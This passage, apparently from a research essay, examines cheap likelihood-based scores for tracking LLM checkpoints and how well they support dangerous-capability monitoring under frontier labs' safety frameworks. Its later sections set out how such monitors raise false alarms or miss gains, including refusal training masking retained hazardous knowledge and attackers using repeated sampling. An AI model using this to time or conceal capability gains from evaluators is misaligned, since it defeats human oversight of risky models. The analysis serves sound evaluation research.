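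The total answer mass of 0.35 is a warning sign, though an ambiguous one. The other 0.65 could belong to Portugal or to harmless variations such as "It was Norway". The warning disappears when

P(reference) > 1 − M

because no unlisted string can then be more probable than the reference answer. If the reference answer also leads the list, it is the most probable answer of all. This can happen well below the threshold of one half that applies when a tester knows only the reference probability. With 0.40 for Norway and 0.10 for each of three distractors, only 0.30 remains for everything else. For most half-trained models, though, the total answer mass is probably too small for this to help.

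Comparing the reference answer with a list of alternatives can also miss a wrong answer that the model words differently from the list. Suppose the list includes the wrong answer "Italy", which has a probability of 0.15, but not "It was Italy", which has 0.30. A reference answer at 0.20 still ranks above "Italy", even though the model is more likely to write "It was Italy". The comparison also misses mistakes that a model makes while writing out its working.

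Scoring the model's whole vocabulary can detect a competing answer that isn't on the list if it is a single token, but longer ones are easiest to find by having the model generate its own answers. A developer who already runs occasional generative tests could add the most common wrong answers from those tests to the distractors. The developer would then have to rescore earlier checkpoints with the new list, because harder options can lower accuracy even when the model hasn't changed.

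## Cheap scores that take wrong answers into account

The forward pass that scores a reference answer also gives the probability of every wrong token at each position, so a tester can learn something about wrong answers without writing distractors or running the model again.

### What one forward pass contains

Take the question "What is the capital of Burkina Faso?" and suppose the tokenizer splits the reference answer, Ouagadougou, into three tokens. With invented probabilities, a single pass might give:

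| Reference token | Its probability | Most probable wrong token | Its probability | Rank of reference token | Token margin | Wrong-token confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ou | 0.20 | Bob | 0.30 | 3 | −0.10 | 0.30 |
| agad | 0.90 | aga | 0.04 | 1 | 0.86 | 0 |
| ougou | 0.95 | ou | 0.02 | 1 | 0.93 | 0 |

Reference likelihood is the product of the three probabilities in the second column, 0.171. The last three columns come from the same pass. A token's rank is one plus the number of tokens with a higher probability. At the first position, "Bob" has 0.30 and "The" has 0.25, so "Ou" ranks third. *Rethinking Neural Decompilation* (2026) uses this definition of rank to study models that recover source code from compiled programs. The token margin is the reference token's probability minus that of the most probable wrong token. Wrong-token confidence is the probability of the most probable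 token if that token is wrong, and zero otherwise.

Rank adds information because the same probability can correspond to different ranks, as Yue, Zhou and colleagues note in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025). *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) argues that rank is also more robust, because settings such as temperature change the probabilities of tokens but not their order. If a model only becomes more confident in its existing choices, its perplexity changes but its token ranks stay the same.

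On ordinary text, though, the correct token's rank may add little to what the usual loss shows. Yue and colleagues measured how often the correct token was among the top k in 24 models from four families. For k up to about 100, the negative logarithm of that fraction fell smoothly as a power of model size, with fitted exponents very close to those for the usual loss. Within a family, both measures evidently improve in much the same way as models get larger.

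Testing software has to calculate these statistics during the pass, because storing all the probabilities is impractical. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 1,000-token solution produces 100 million probabilities, which take up about 400 megabytes.

### Wrong answers that begin differently

The pass gives probabilities only for the next token after each correct beginning. Bobo-Dioulasso, the second-largest city in Burkina Faso, is a plausible wrong answer, but the model can no longer give it once the text contains "Ou". The pass therefore reflects it only in the 0.30 for "Bob" at the first position. If the model nearly always continues "Bob" to Bobo-Dioulasso, that answer has a probability of almost 0.30 and is more probable than Ouagadougou. If the model spreads the 0.30 over many continuations, Ouagadougou may still be the most probable answer. Telling these cases apart requires another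 pass, over text that begins with "Bob".

The first pass does set a ceiling. If a wrong answer departs from the reference at position t, then

P(wrong answer) ≤ p(y₁) × … × p(yₜ₋₁) × p(most probable wrong token at t)

In the example, the ceilings for the three positions are 0.30, 0.008 and 0.0036. If no wrong first token had a probability above 0.15, all three ceilings would be below Ouagadougou's probability of 0.171, so Ouagadougou would be more probable than any answer that departs from it. A tester who knows only the reference answer's probability can conclude this only if that probability exceeds one half. Using the probabilities of competing tokens therefore extends the guarantee to more questions, with almost no extra computation.

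A competing token can still start a right answer, as "The" does in "The capital is Ouagadougou". *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports tests in which researchers forced a model to start with a less probable token and then let it finish. Gemma4-31B-it gave its most probable first token 99.5% of the probability, about three million times as much as its twentieth most probable, yet it was right almost equally often with either. In a base model, accuracy fell from 70% with the most probable token to 55% with the twentieth. A model has room to recover from an odd start in a full response, but not in a one-word answer.

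Averages over tokens also hide how quickly errors compound. Yue and colleagues point out that if the correct token ranks first with probability q at each position, and positions are independent, greedy decoding reproduces an N-token answer with probability qᴺ. For 20 tokens, that is 36% when q is 0.95 and 82% when q is 0.99. A small rise in average token accuracy can therefore come with a large rise in the share of answers reproduced exactly.

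### Eighty statistics over expert solutions

The most thorough test of token statistics is *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, by Patel, Reddy and colleagues. Instead of short reference answers, they score long solutions written by strong models, which they call expert solutions. For each token they calculate ten statistics: the loss, the rank, one divided by the rank, the margin, the wrong-token confidence, the entropy (how widely the model spreads its probability), and whether the expert's token is among the top one, two, three or five. Their margin has the opposite sign to the one in the table above and is zero whenever the expert's token ranks first.

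They then average each statistic over the solution with one of eight weightings:

score = (m₁w₁ + … + m_T w_T) ÷ (w₁ + … + w_T)

Here mₜ is the statistic and wₜ is the weight at position t. The weights can be equal, or they can be larger for tokens to which the model assigns high or low probability, positions where its prediction is certain or uncertain, common or rare tokens, or tokens with a typical loss. The choice can change the score a lot. For Ouagadougou, top-one accuracy is 67% with equal weights but 16% with weights of 1 − p, which put most of the weight on the difficult first token.

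Combining ten statistics with eight weightings gives 80 scores, all from one forward pass per solution. The team used only the last 1,000 tokens of each solution, which worked better than using the whole text. They also kept solutions that reached a wrong answer. Scoring took less than five minutes, while generating answers to a 100-problem benchmark took about two hours.

In the first experiment, the team ranked 18 reasoning models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. They chose or fitted each score using four benchmarks and 60% of the models, then tested it on the other two benchmarks with all 18 models. The table shows each score's average rank correlation with the models' accuracy.

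| Score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Loss on general web text | 0.36 |
| One token statistic | 0.54 |
| Three token statistics combined | 0.78 |
| All 80 combined | 0.81 |

The loss in the top row wasn't fitted to known accuracies, so some of the gap between 0.36 and 0.81 comes from fitting. The scores also use different text, with one computed on web pages and the others on solutions to the benchmark problems. This comparison therefore can't show how much the wrong tokens contribute. A fairer test would combine different weightings of the loss on the same solutions, fitted in the same way. The closest available result is for MMLU-Pro, where replacing web text with expert solutions didn't help by itself, since the correlation for plain loss was only 0.27 in magnitude on the solutions, compared with 0.52 on web text.

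When the team could use only one statistic, the procedure most often picked top-one accuracy weighted toward rare tokens (32% of the time). Patel and colleagues explain that rare tokens, such as technical terms and key numbers, are where models differ. But the weight is one minus the token's frequency. If frequency means a share of all tokens, a token that makes up 5% of the text has a weight of 0.95 and a very rare one has nearly 1, so the weighting is almost equal.

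No single statistic was best on every benchmark. Even the one the team chose with knowledge of all the results had an average correlation of only 0.62, ranging from 0.43 to 0.81 on individual benchmarks. The best set of three, chosen with the same knowledge, reached 0.88. It combined entropy, margin and top-five accuracy on common tokens, with a negative coefficient on the last.

### Corpora and later checkpoints

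In the second experiment, top-five accuracy on common tokens was the best score. The team used the DataDecide models, which Magnusson and colleagues had trained on 25 corpora, and scored solutions written by a 70-billion-parameter model. Top-five accuracy on common tokens reached a decision accuracy above 0.85 with about one hundred-thousandth of the 1-billion-parameter models' compute. Matching that with the small models' own benchmark accuracy took roughly 10,000 times as much compute.

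That factor exaggerates the improvement over reference likelihood, which had already done better than small models' accuracy on the same corpora. The team also reports the best of 80 scores without describing a separate set of corpora for choosing it, so the result is probably somewhat inflated. Oddly, the statistic that best identifies good training data has a negative coefficient in the best combination for ranking finished models. This may be because tiny models differ mainly in how well they predict common words, which all the larger ones predict well.

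The third experiment is the most relevant to monitoring because it follows a single run, the pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. For each of ten benchmarks, the team fitted a curve relating a token statistic to accuracy over the first 80,000 steps, then tested the curve at step 1.4 million. They selected the statistic using only the early checkpoints. The table gives the errors in percentage points, along with the errors of curves based on web-text loss or the number of training steps.

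| Benchmark | Selected statistic | Error: token statistic | Error: web-text loss | Error: training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Top five, equal weights | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| BoolQ | Top five, uncertain positions | 3.7 | 11.1 | 3.4 |
| Social IQa | Top three, rare tokens | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| WinoGrande | Top two, rare tokens | 1.0 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| ARC Challenge | Top three, improbable tokens | 2.2 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
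| ARC Easy | Top three, probable tokens | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | Top one, rare tokens | 0.4 | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| MMLU | Top two, common tokens | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| OpenBookQA | Top one, uncertain positions | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| PIQA | One divided by rank, probable tokens | 2.9 | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| Average | | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

Token statistics had less than half the average error of web-text loss, but they were the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks. They were clearly less accurate on ARC Easy, where they were off by 4.9 points and loss by 0.1, and on OpenBookQA, although Patel and colleagues write that their method was comparable on the other five. The average also comes from only ten errors at one checkpoint of one run, so a few predictions that were close by chance could account for much of the advantage.

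The procedure selected a different statistic for every benchmark, and all ten depend on rank. It never selected margin or wrong-token confidence, which measure how strongly the model prefers a wrong token. Loss on the expert solutions was also a candidate but was never selected. This is mild evidence that counting the tokens ranked above the right one is more useful than the right token's probability alone, but the paper doesn't report how close the loss came to being selected.

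The curves also seem to use the statistic's measured value at the final checkpoint. If so, the 2.4 points include the error of converting a low-compute score into accuracy late in a run, but not the error of predicting that score from step 80,000. The team tested such predictions separately, on the six hard benchmarks. Curves fitted to data up to step 350,000 predicted the selected statistics at step 1.3 million with an average error of 3% of their range. These were predictions of the statistics, not of the model's accuracy.

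### Scoring a longer text

A different way to improve reference likelihood is to leave the formula mostly alone and change the text. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, have a strong model write out its reasoning and measure how probable a small model finds it. Their method, rBridge, also weights each token:

weighted loss = −log p(token) × w(token)

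The weight w is the strong model's probability for the token, averaged over the token's letters because the two models may split text differently, and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It is meant to make formatting and incidental phrasing count less. The score still ignores the small model's wrong tokens.

Koh and colleagues used 15 checkpoints from each of two models trained on the same data, one with 1 billion parameters and one with 13 billion. They fitted curves predicting the large model's accuracy from the small model's score. The table gives R², the fraction of the variation in that accuracy that the curve explains.

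| Benchmark | Benchmark's own reference answers | Strong model's reasoning, unweighted | Strong model's reasoning, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.853 | 0.947 | 0.944 |
| MATH500 | 0.861 | 0.864 | 0.890 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.166 | 0.950 | 0.969 |
| MMLU-Pro (science and engineering) | 0.207 | 0.897 | 0.897 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.139 | 0.890 | 0.890 |
| HumanEval | 0.685 | 0.655 | 0.652 |
| Average | 0.485 | 0.867 | 0.874 |

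Nearly all the improvement comes from the new text, and the weights add only 0.007 on average. Most of the improvement is on the three benchmarks with short answers, where the average rises from 0.17 to 0.91 without weights. The average barely changes (0.80 to 0.82) on GSM8K and MATH500, which already supply worked solutions, and HumanEval, which supplies whole programs.

A shared upward trend probably inflates all these values, but it doesn't explain the differences between columns, since all three scores come from the same checkpoints.

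A longer text could help because the reasoning gives the model something to work from before it reaches the answer. Wording probably also matters less, partly because an average over hundreds of tokens is less sensitive to one awkward word. The average loss on the strong model's reasoning was also 74.7% lower than on the benchmarks' reference answers, which Koh and colleagues take as a sign that the reasoning looks more like ordinary training text.

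The probabilities themselves suggest another reason. A token with a probability above one half must rank first, so the bound for whole answers also works for tokens:

fraction of tokens ranked first ≥ 1 − average bits per token

At 0.3 bits per token, the right token ranks first at least 70% of the time. We can therefore infer a lot about the wrong tokens from a good likelihood on long, fluent text, but almost nothing from a probability of 0.01 on a short answer. However, many of the tokens ranked first are easy ones, such as punctuation and common words, and the wrong digit that ruins a solution can still be among the other 30%. A strong model is also confident about easy tokens, which may be why weighting by its confidence adds so little.

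So a longer text repairs only part of the fault, and the score still can't show whether the model would prefer a flawed solution.

For choosing training data, scoring the longer text beat scoring short answers in a direct comparison. On the DataDecide corpora, rBridge reached a decision accuracy of 80.8%, averaged over ARC Challenge and CommonsenseQA. With at least 100 times less compute, it matched the best of five other scores, which included the probability of the benchmark's own reference answer. Patel and colleagues got better results than rBridge at almost every level of compute, but they compared against their own reimplementation of it, in which a different model wrote the reasoning.

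Koh and colleagues also tested whether fitted curves carry over to new data, using curves fitted on one dataset to predict the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on another. The error was below 1.5 points on four benchmarks, but on CommonsenseQA the predicted accuracy was 54.3% and the actual accuracy was 44.6%. Comparing unrelated models is harder still. On the 18 reasoning models, Patel and colleagues measured a rank correlation of 0.33 for rBridge, slightly worse than web-text loss.

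### One action, scored three ways

Most of these studies change the text and the score together. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a direct comparison because it scores the same material with and without wrong answers. The researchers wanted to predict which base models would make good programming agents after further training. They took successful sessions by stronger models, reran each task's tests after every code change, and identified the first action that made the tests pass. They then tested ten base models from that point in the session. The table shows how well each score predicted the ranking of the models' finished versions on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems.

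| Score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Bits per byte of the successful action | 0.964 |
| Choosing its letter from four listed actions | 0.867 |
| Choosing the listed action with the lowest bits per byte | 0.665 |
| Writing an action that passes the tests, with 32 attempts | 0.951 |

Reference likelihood did very well here, and comparing it with the likelihoods of failed actions made the ranking much worse. This may be partly because the failed actions came from different models than the successful ones, so differences in style could have affected the choice. When the models saw all four actions together and could reason before giving a letter, most of the loss disappeared. The gap between 0.964 and 0.867 is small for ten models and may be due to chance.

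Scoring every step of the session instead of only the decisive one lowered the correlation from 0.964 to 0.915. Yu and colleagues caution that likelihood alone can't establish whether an action solves the task, because two actions that differ by one character can have nearly the same score. They tested ten very different models, which are probably easier to rank than neighbouring checkpoints.

### Predicting success from activations

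Liu and colleagues train a probe to predict how likely a language model is to answer a question correctly, so routine tests don't require scoring any answers. The probe is a small network whose input is the model's activations for the question, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes the text.

To train the probe, the team has the checkpoint write eight answers to each training question and records the fraction that are right. The probe learns to predict that fraction. The labels therefore reflect the wrong answers the model actually writes, so nobody has to list them. At later checkpoints, the probe needs only one pass over each question and no reference answer.

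The team reports accuracy mainly as AUROC, the full name for the AUC measure. A question counts as solved if at least half of the model's sampled answers are right. AUROC is the fraction of all pairs of one solved and one unsolved question in which the solved question gets the higher prediction, with ties counting half. For example, if two solved questions have predictions of 0.8 and 0.4, and three unsolved ones have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, five of the six pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.83.

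On one Olmo 3 checkpoint with 7 billion parameters, the best probe averaged 0.79 over six benchmarks, ranging from 0.67 on MMLU to 0.92 on HumanEval. A straight-line fit to the model's loss on the question averaged 0.58, barely better than guessing. That loss measures how predictable the question's wording is and doesn't involve the reference answer. The team didn't test reference likelihood on the same questions, so the comparison doesn't show that probes beat it.

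AUROC also leaves out something a monitor needs. Halving every prediction wouldn't change the order of any pair, but it would halve the predicted accuracy. The team's own stress test shows the problem. They damaged the checkpoint by adding random noise to its weights and ran the probe again:

| Checkpoint | Actual average score | Predicted average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.8% | 51.6% |
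| Some noise | 45.9% | 50.4% |
| More noise | 29.2% | 45.6% |

The score fell by 20.5 points, but the probe predicted a drop of only 6. Its AUROC on the most damaged checkpoint was still 0.76. Liu and colleagues reasonably describe the probe as a warning signal for substantial damage. A developer who treated its predictions as actual accuracies would badly underestimate the damage.

A probe's ordering of questions transfers well to later checkpoints. A probe trained at step 200,000 had an AUROC of 0.76 there and 0.75 at the end of pretraining. On Apertus-8B, a model from another developer, the AUROC of a probe trained at step 400,000 fell only from 0.78 to 0.74 by the last checkpoint, but its squared error rose from 0.080 to 0.138. A new probe trained on the last checkpoint had a squared error of 0.109, so retraining would have removed about half of the increase.

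Retraining the probe takes time, however. A generative test of the base model takes 47 minutes and a probe test takes 3, but the team first spent 5.9 hours generating and grading answers and another 2.5 hours training the probe. At those rates, the probe starts saving time at the twelfth test, and retraining it more often than that would save nothing. Models that write long answers need fewer tests to reach that point. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length, preparation took almost 115 hours, but each probe test was 232 times faster than generation, so the probe made up for the preparation time after nine tests.

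A simpler way to save time is to generate answers to only a random sample of questions. The team chose a 2% sample to match the probe's total time over 50 tests. The sample's estimate of overall MMLU accuracy was off by 3.2 points, compared with 1.6 for the probe. But a sample needs no training and can't go out of date as the model changes.

### What each method needs

The table compares these methods with plain reference likelihood and multiple choice.

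| Method | Extra computation | Material needed | Wrong answers seen | Evidence on later checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference likelihood | None | Reference answers | None | Followed written answers well on one of Hangya and colleagues' four benchmarks |
| Token ranks and margins on a short reference answer | Almost none | Reference answers | Single wrong tokens after a correct beginning | No direct test |
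| Token statistics on expert solutions (Patel and colleagues) | One pass over a longer text | Solutions from a strong model, and known accuracies for choosing a statistic | Single wrong tokens along one solution | Average error of 2.4 points late in one run |
| rBridge (Koh and colleagues) | One pass over a longer text | A strong model's reasoning and token probabilities, for under $10 per benchmark | None | Good fits within one run, and one test on a second dataset |
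| Multiple choice | About 15 minutes more per checkpoint in Hangya and colleagues' study | Distractors | Listed answers | Average correlations of 0.71 to 0.87 with written answers within runs |
| Activation probe (Liu and colleagues) | 8.4 hours of preparation, then 3 minutes per checkpoint | Thousands of questions with graded answers | Any the model wrote during labelling | Orders questions almost as well later, but understates a sharp decline |

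None of the studies compares all these methods on the same checkpoints. A useful start would be to calculate token ranks for the TriviaQA answers in Hangya and colleagues' runs, where reference likelihood fell while the models' written answers improved. If the ranks improved, they would reveal the progress that likelihood missed, with no extra passes. If they got worse too, the developer would need distractors or written answers to detect that progress.

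## Which monitoring conclusions the score can support

A developer who chooses the wrong training data gets a somewhat less accurate model. Developers of the most capable models also test for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and a wrong conclusion from those tests could leave a model without safeguards it needs. These developers describe what they want from the tests in their published safety frameworks.

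### Light tests and full tests

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) gives the most detail on testing checkpoints. It defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company assesses risk on various checkpoints during development, "as appropriate", and runs a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release. For later versions of the model, staff first look for a meaningful change in ability, using general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size. They may also run lightweight versions of the dangerous-capability tests to confirm that the model is still below the critical levels. These checks use checkpoints taken after a post-training run rather than partway through pretraining.

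Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds, which should flag a model that may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Internal and external experts look more closely at a model that reaches an alert threshold. If progress is so fast that the safety buffer no longer seems adequate, the company may test more often or adjust the thresholds.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar division. Scalable evaluations are automated tests with "indicative thresholds" set in advance. Deep dives check those results with evidence that takes more work to gather, such as expert attempts to draw out harmful behaviour or laboratory studies. Most testing happens before deployment, but OpenAI will select a checkpoint to test during development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk before release. A model at the highest level, Critical, needs safeguards even during development,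 and OpenAI's rule is to halt further development until it has specified adequate ones. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting this framework in August 2026.

A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, is the company's public summary of its safety measures under the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. In it, OpenAI says that it may assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and that it runs scalable evaluations before deployment. It adds that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them does not necessarily mean the model has reached it.

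Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets no interval for testing during training. Under version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models it has already analysed. The 2024 version, by contrast, called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (which also counts more efficient algorithms) or six months of post-training improvements. Anthropic had previously used three months instead of six, but found that this made teams put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods, a drawback that GPU-hours don't measure.

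None of the three companies discloses in its description of these tests how it scores answers, so there is no basis for assuming that any of them uses reference likelihood. Some of their requirements suggest that the models write out their answers. For example, OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses and gives it the best available scaffolding, which is software that helps a model use tools and work in steps. Scaffolding makes little difference if the tester only looks up the probability of a fixed string.

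An early result can prompt fuller tests without settling the question. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra, based on expert assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days. After further tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, that the model did meet the threshold.

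Developers may soon need more evidence of this kind partway through training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run.

### What each conclusion requires

The easiest conclusion to support is that the model is still learning. If reference likelihood rises over many checkpoints of one run, with an unchanged data mixture, the model has learned something that makes these answers more predictable, which could be the facts, the vocabulary or the answer format. To conclude that it is learning the facts, the developer also needs evidence that the right answers are becoming more likely relative to wrong ones. A flat or falling score doesn't show that learning has stopped, since the likelihood of TriviaQA answers fell while the models' written answers improved.

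If each checkpoint's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of σ, the developer can conclude that checkpoint A is better than checkpoint B at the 5% significance level only when A's score is better by more than about 2.8σ. If σ is 0.005 bits per byte, the gap must exceed 0.014 bits per byte.

Even a significant gap shows only that the scores differ, and there is little evidence that the scores rank neighbouring checkpoints correctly. Magnusson and colleagues compared training corpora rather than neighbouring checkpoints, and in Min's experiment the method with the best final bits per byte had the lowest HellaSwag accuracy. It seems reasonable to use the score to discard a clearly worse training recipe, but not to decide which of the last few checkpoints to release.

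To claim that accuracy is now 40%, a developer needs a curve that converts likelihood into accuracy. The curve should be fitted to models that had similar training and answered the same questions in the same prompt style, ideally with some scoring above 40% and some below. One of Bhagia and colleagues' forecasts was off by more than 10 points, so the developer should report a range and check the curve on each benchmark separately.

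Concluding that a model has crossed a threshold relies on the same curve. If a missed crossing would be serious, the developer can set the alarm lower to allow for the curve's error:

alert level = threshold − conversion error − growth before the next full test

Suppose the threshold is 50% accuracy, the conversion could be off by 10 points, and accuracy could rise by 6 points before the next full test. The alarm should then go off at an estimated accuracy of 34%. Google DeepMind describes its alert thresholds in similar terms, though without a formula. The growth estimate is the weak point because it usually comes from past progress. A sudden jump, such as the one that occurred when Bhagia and colleagues' models learned to answer with option letters, could take a model past the threshold between tests.

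A benchmark score is also only a proxy for the danger. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats. A separate argument is needed to show that scoring 50% on a set of questions indicates this. Reference likelihood is even less direct, because the developer first has to convert it into that percentage.

A low likelihood for the reference answer can't rule out a capability, because the model may assign a higher likelihood to another wording or need to work the problem out first. The score therefore can't justify skipping a fuller test, though it could be a reason to run one.

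### Two errors on a test of hazardous knowledge

Suppose a developer monitors a model's performance on multiple-choice questions about troubleshooting dangerous laboratory work. The table shows invented probabilities for one question at three checkpoints. All four answers are 12 bytes long.

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | 0.002 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
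| Wrong answer 1 | 0.003 | 0.030 | 0.005 |
| Wrong answer 2 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Wrong answer 3 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Total answer mass | 0.007 | 0.070 | 0.045 |
| Answer share | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Bits per byte | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Multiple-choice result | wrong | wrong | right |

Between checkpoints 1 and 2, the model trains on many ordinary biology papers and learns the subject's vocabulary. All four answers become ten times as likely. Bits per byte improves sharply, which could set off an alarm, but the model is no better at distinguishing the right procedure from the wrong ones. The whole gain comes from the total answer mass term in the share and mass identity.

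This pattern is plausible, because Schaeffer and colleagues found that right and wrong answers tend to gain probability together as compute increases. The alarm may still be useful as a forecast. In the DataDecide experiment, total answer mass in very small models helped predict which training data would make larger models more accurate. Familiarity with a dangerous subject could likewise come before competence, although nobody should report that familiarity as competence.

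A false alarm wastes little work if it leads only to multiple-choice scoring, but much more if it leads to laboratory studies. Repeated false alarms can also make a later miss more likely. If a closer assessment finds that a model is still far from a critical level, Google DeepMind may update the alert threshold. This makes sense if the score measures the capability, but if it mostly reflects vocabulary, a less sensitive threshold will reduce the number of alarms without making the remaining ones more reliable.

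Between checkpoints 2 and 3, the probability of wrong answer 1 falls from 0.030 to 0.005, and the difference goes to strings that aren't on the list. The reference answer stays at 0.020 but now ranks first among the four listed answers. If this happened on 30 of 100 questions, accuracy would rise by 30 points while bits per byte stayed the same. The score is unlikely to stay perfectly flat in practice, but a change small enough to look like noise would hide the improvement just as well.

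Safety training can hide even more. Suppose that after checkpoint 3, the model learns to refuse such questions 99% of the time, and all four answers become a hundred times less likely. The reference answer falls to 0.0002, and bits per byte rises to 1.02, worse than at checkpoint 1. The answer share is still 0.44, so the model may know as much as before. An attacker who gets past the refusals could still use that knowledge, which is a good reason to test a version that rarely refuses, as OpenAI does.

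Missing a change is the more serious error, because nothing prompts the developer to look further. If fuller tests ran only when reference likelihood signaled a problem, the developer would still miss the same changes. Some fuller tests therefore have to run at fixed points, regardless of the score.

### When a rare right answer is enough

So far, accuracy has served as the standard by which reference likelihood fails. But accuracy can also miss a dangerous capability, because someone who wants a harmful answer can ask more than once. If each independently sampled answer is right with probability p, the chance of at least one right answer in k attempts is

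1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If the probability p of giving the right answer on each attempt is 0.05, the probability of giving it at least once in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.994. A model that scores zero on a question because its first choice is wrong could still be almost certain to produce the right answer within 100 attempts.

If the model samples at temperature 1 and the probabilities in the table include stopping after the answer, the chance of seeing the reference answer at least once in 100 attempts rises from 18% at checkpoint 1 to 87% at checkpoint 2. For an attacker who can recognise the right answer, the false alarm was therefore a real increase in danger. The missed change between checkpoints 2 and 3 makes no difference to that attacker, because the probability of the right answer stayed the same.

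How well reference likelihood indicates risk depends on whether the attacker can check the answers. An attacker targeting a computer system can often run a piece of code and see whether it works. Someone with 100 conflicting laboratory instructions may need an experiment to find out which is right. A person who can't check might use the most frequent answer. At checkpoint 2, wrong answer 1 would turn up about three times in 100 attempts and the right answer about twice. At checkpoint 3, the right answer would turn up twice as often as any wrong answer on the list. Reference likelihood alone is a poor guide for this attacker because it doesn't measure how the right answer ranks against the wrong ones.

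The argument is therefore strongest for cyberattacks and other tasks where success can be checked quickly. It also fits the frameworks' focus on what an attacker could get out of a model rather than on its first reply. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better methods of drawing out its abilities may be found later.

It doesn't justify using an average log-likelihood, though. The table compares two invented models on four questions.

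| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a right answer on each question | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.005, 0.005 |
| Average natural logarithm | −3.00 | −3.00 |
| Expected accuracy with one attempt | 5% | 25% |
| Expected share solved within 100 attempts | 99% | 70% |

The averages are identical, but B is better with one attempt and A is better with 100. Averaging the plain probabilities doesn't solve this either. One model might have a probability of 0.05 on every question, while another always solves 5% of the questions and never solves the rest. Both average 0.05, but within 100 attempts the first solves 99% of the questions and the second still solves 5%. The developer needs a separate probability for each question.

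The probability that a model answers correctly includes the probability of every answer a grader would accept, even those the model reaches by writing out its working. The probability of the reference answer alone is only a lower bound on this total, and can be far below it.

A minimum can still be useful, because sampling often misses rare successes. If 100 sampled answers to a question are all wrong, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3%. Yet at p = 0.3%, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of success. One forward pass gives the exact probability of the reference answer, however small. A developer could put each question's probability into the formula in place of p. The average of the results is a lower limit on the share of questions the model would solve within k attempts at temperature 1, with the same prompt. This requires no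 extra forward passes, but the developer has to keep the score for each question, not just the benchmark average.

### A testing schedule

A developer could compute reference likelihood at every checkpoint, compare the right answers with distractors at some, and have the model write its own answers at a few. This schedule is an inference from the studies, none of which tested it as a whole.

Hangya and colleagues' timings give a rough idea of the cost. For their largest Pythia model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the four benchmarks together took 13.6 minutes with reference likelihood, 41.4 with multiple choice and 358.4 with generation, on one graphics card. For a run with 100 checkpoints, the schedule might look like this:

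| Test | Checkpoints | Hours on one card |
|---|---|---|
| Reference likelihood only | 80 | 18.2 |
| Multiple choice, which also yields the reference likelihood | 20 | 13.8 |
| Written answers | 5 of those 20 | 29.9 |
| Total | 100 | 61.9 |

Generating answers at all 100 checkpoints would take 597 hours. Using multiple choice at every checkpoint, with the same five generative tests, would take 99 hours, 37 more than the schedule. The extra time is negligible compared with training, so a developer with good distractors might as well use them every time. Scoring only the reference answer makes more sense when there are no distractors, when the answers are long worked solutions, or when the developer wants to check far more often. Token ranks from the same pass would add some information about wrong answers with almost no extra computation.

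The generative tests need a fixed schedule. Anthropic's old rule, which called for a new assessment after each fourfold increase in compute, wasn't designed for use within a single run and would be a poor guide there. With 100 evenly spaced checkpoints, the tests would fall at checkpoints 1, 4, 16 and 64, leaving almost half the run between the last two. Testing at checkpoints 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 instead would limit how long a change can go unnoticed. The developer could reasonably skip the first of these tests and rely on the other two formats, because written answers are nearly all wrong early in training.

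Some events should also trigger an extra test. If reference likelihood rises by more than the noise, the model should take a multiple-choice test to show whether the right answers have become more likely relative to the wrong ones. An unexplained fall should trigger the same test. If multiple-choice accuracy, or an estimate based on it, reaches the alert level, the model should then be tested on writing its own answers, followed by expert testing if those answers are worrying.

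Testing repeated attempts takes far longer. Sampling 100 answers per question at all five generative tests would take about 3,000 hours if each answer took as long as the first, though generating many at once would reduce this. The developer could instead sample repeatedly on a random selection of questions at only one or two late checkpoints. Adding the questions with the highest reference probabilities would help find rare successes, but the developer should report those results separately because including them would inflate the average.

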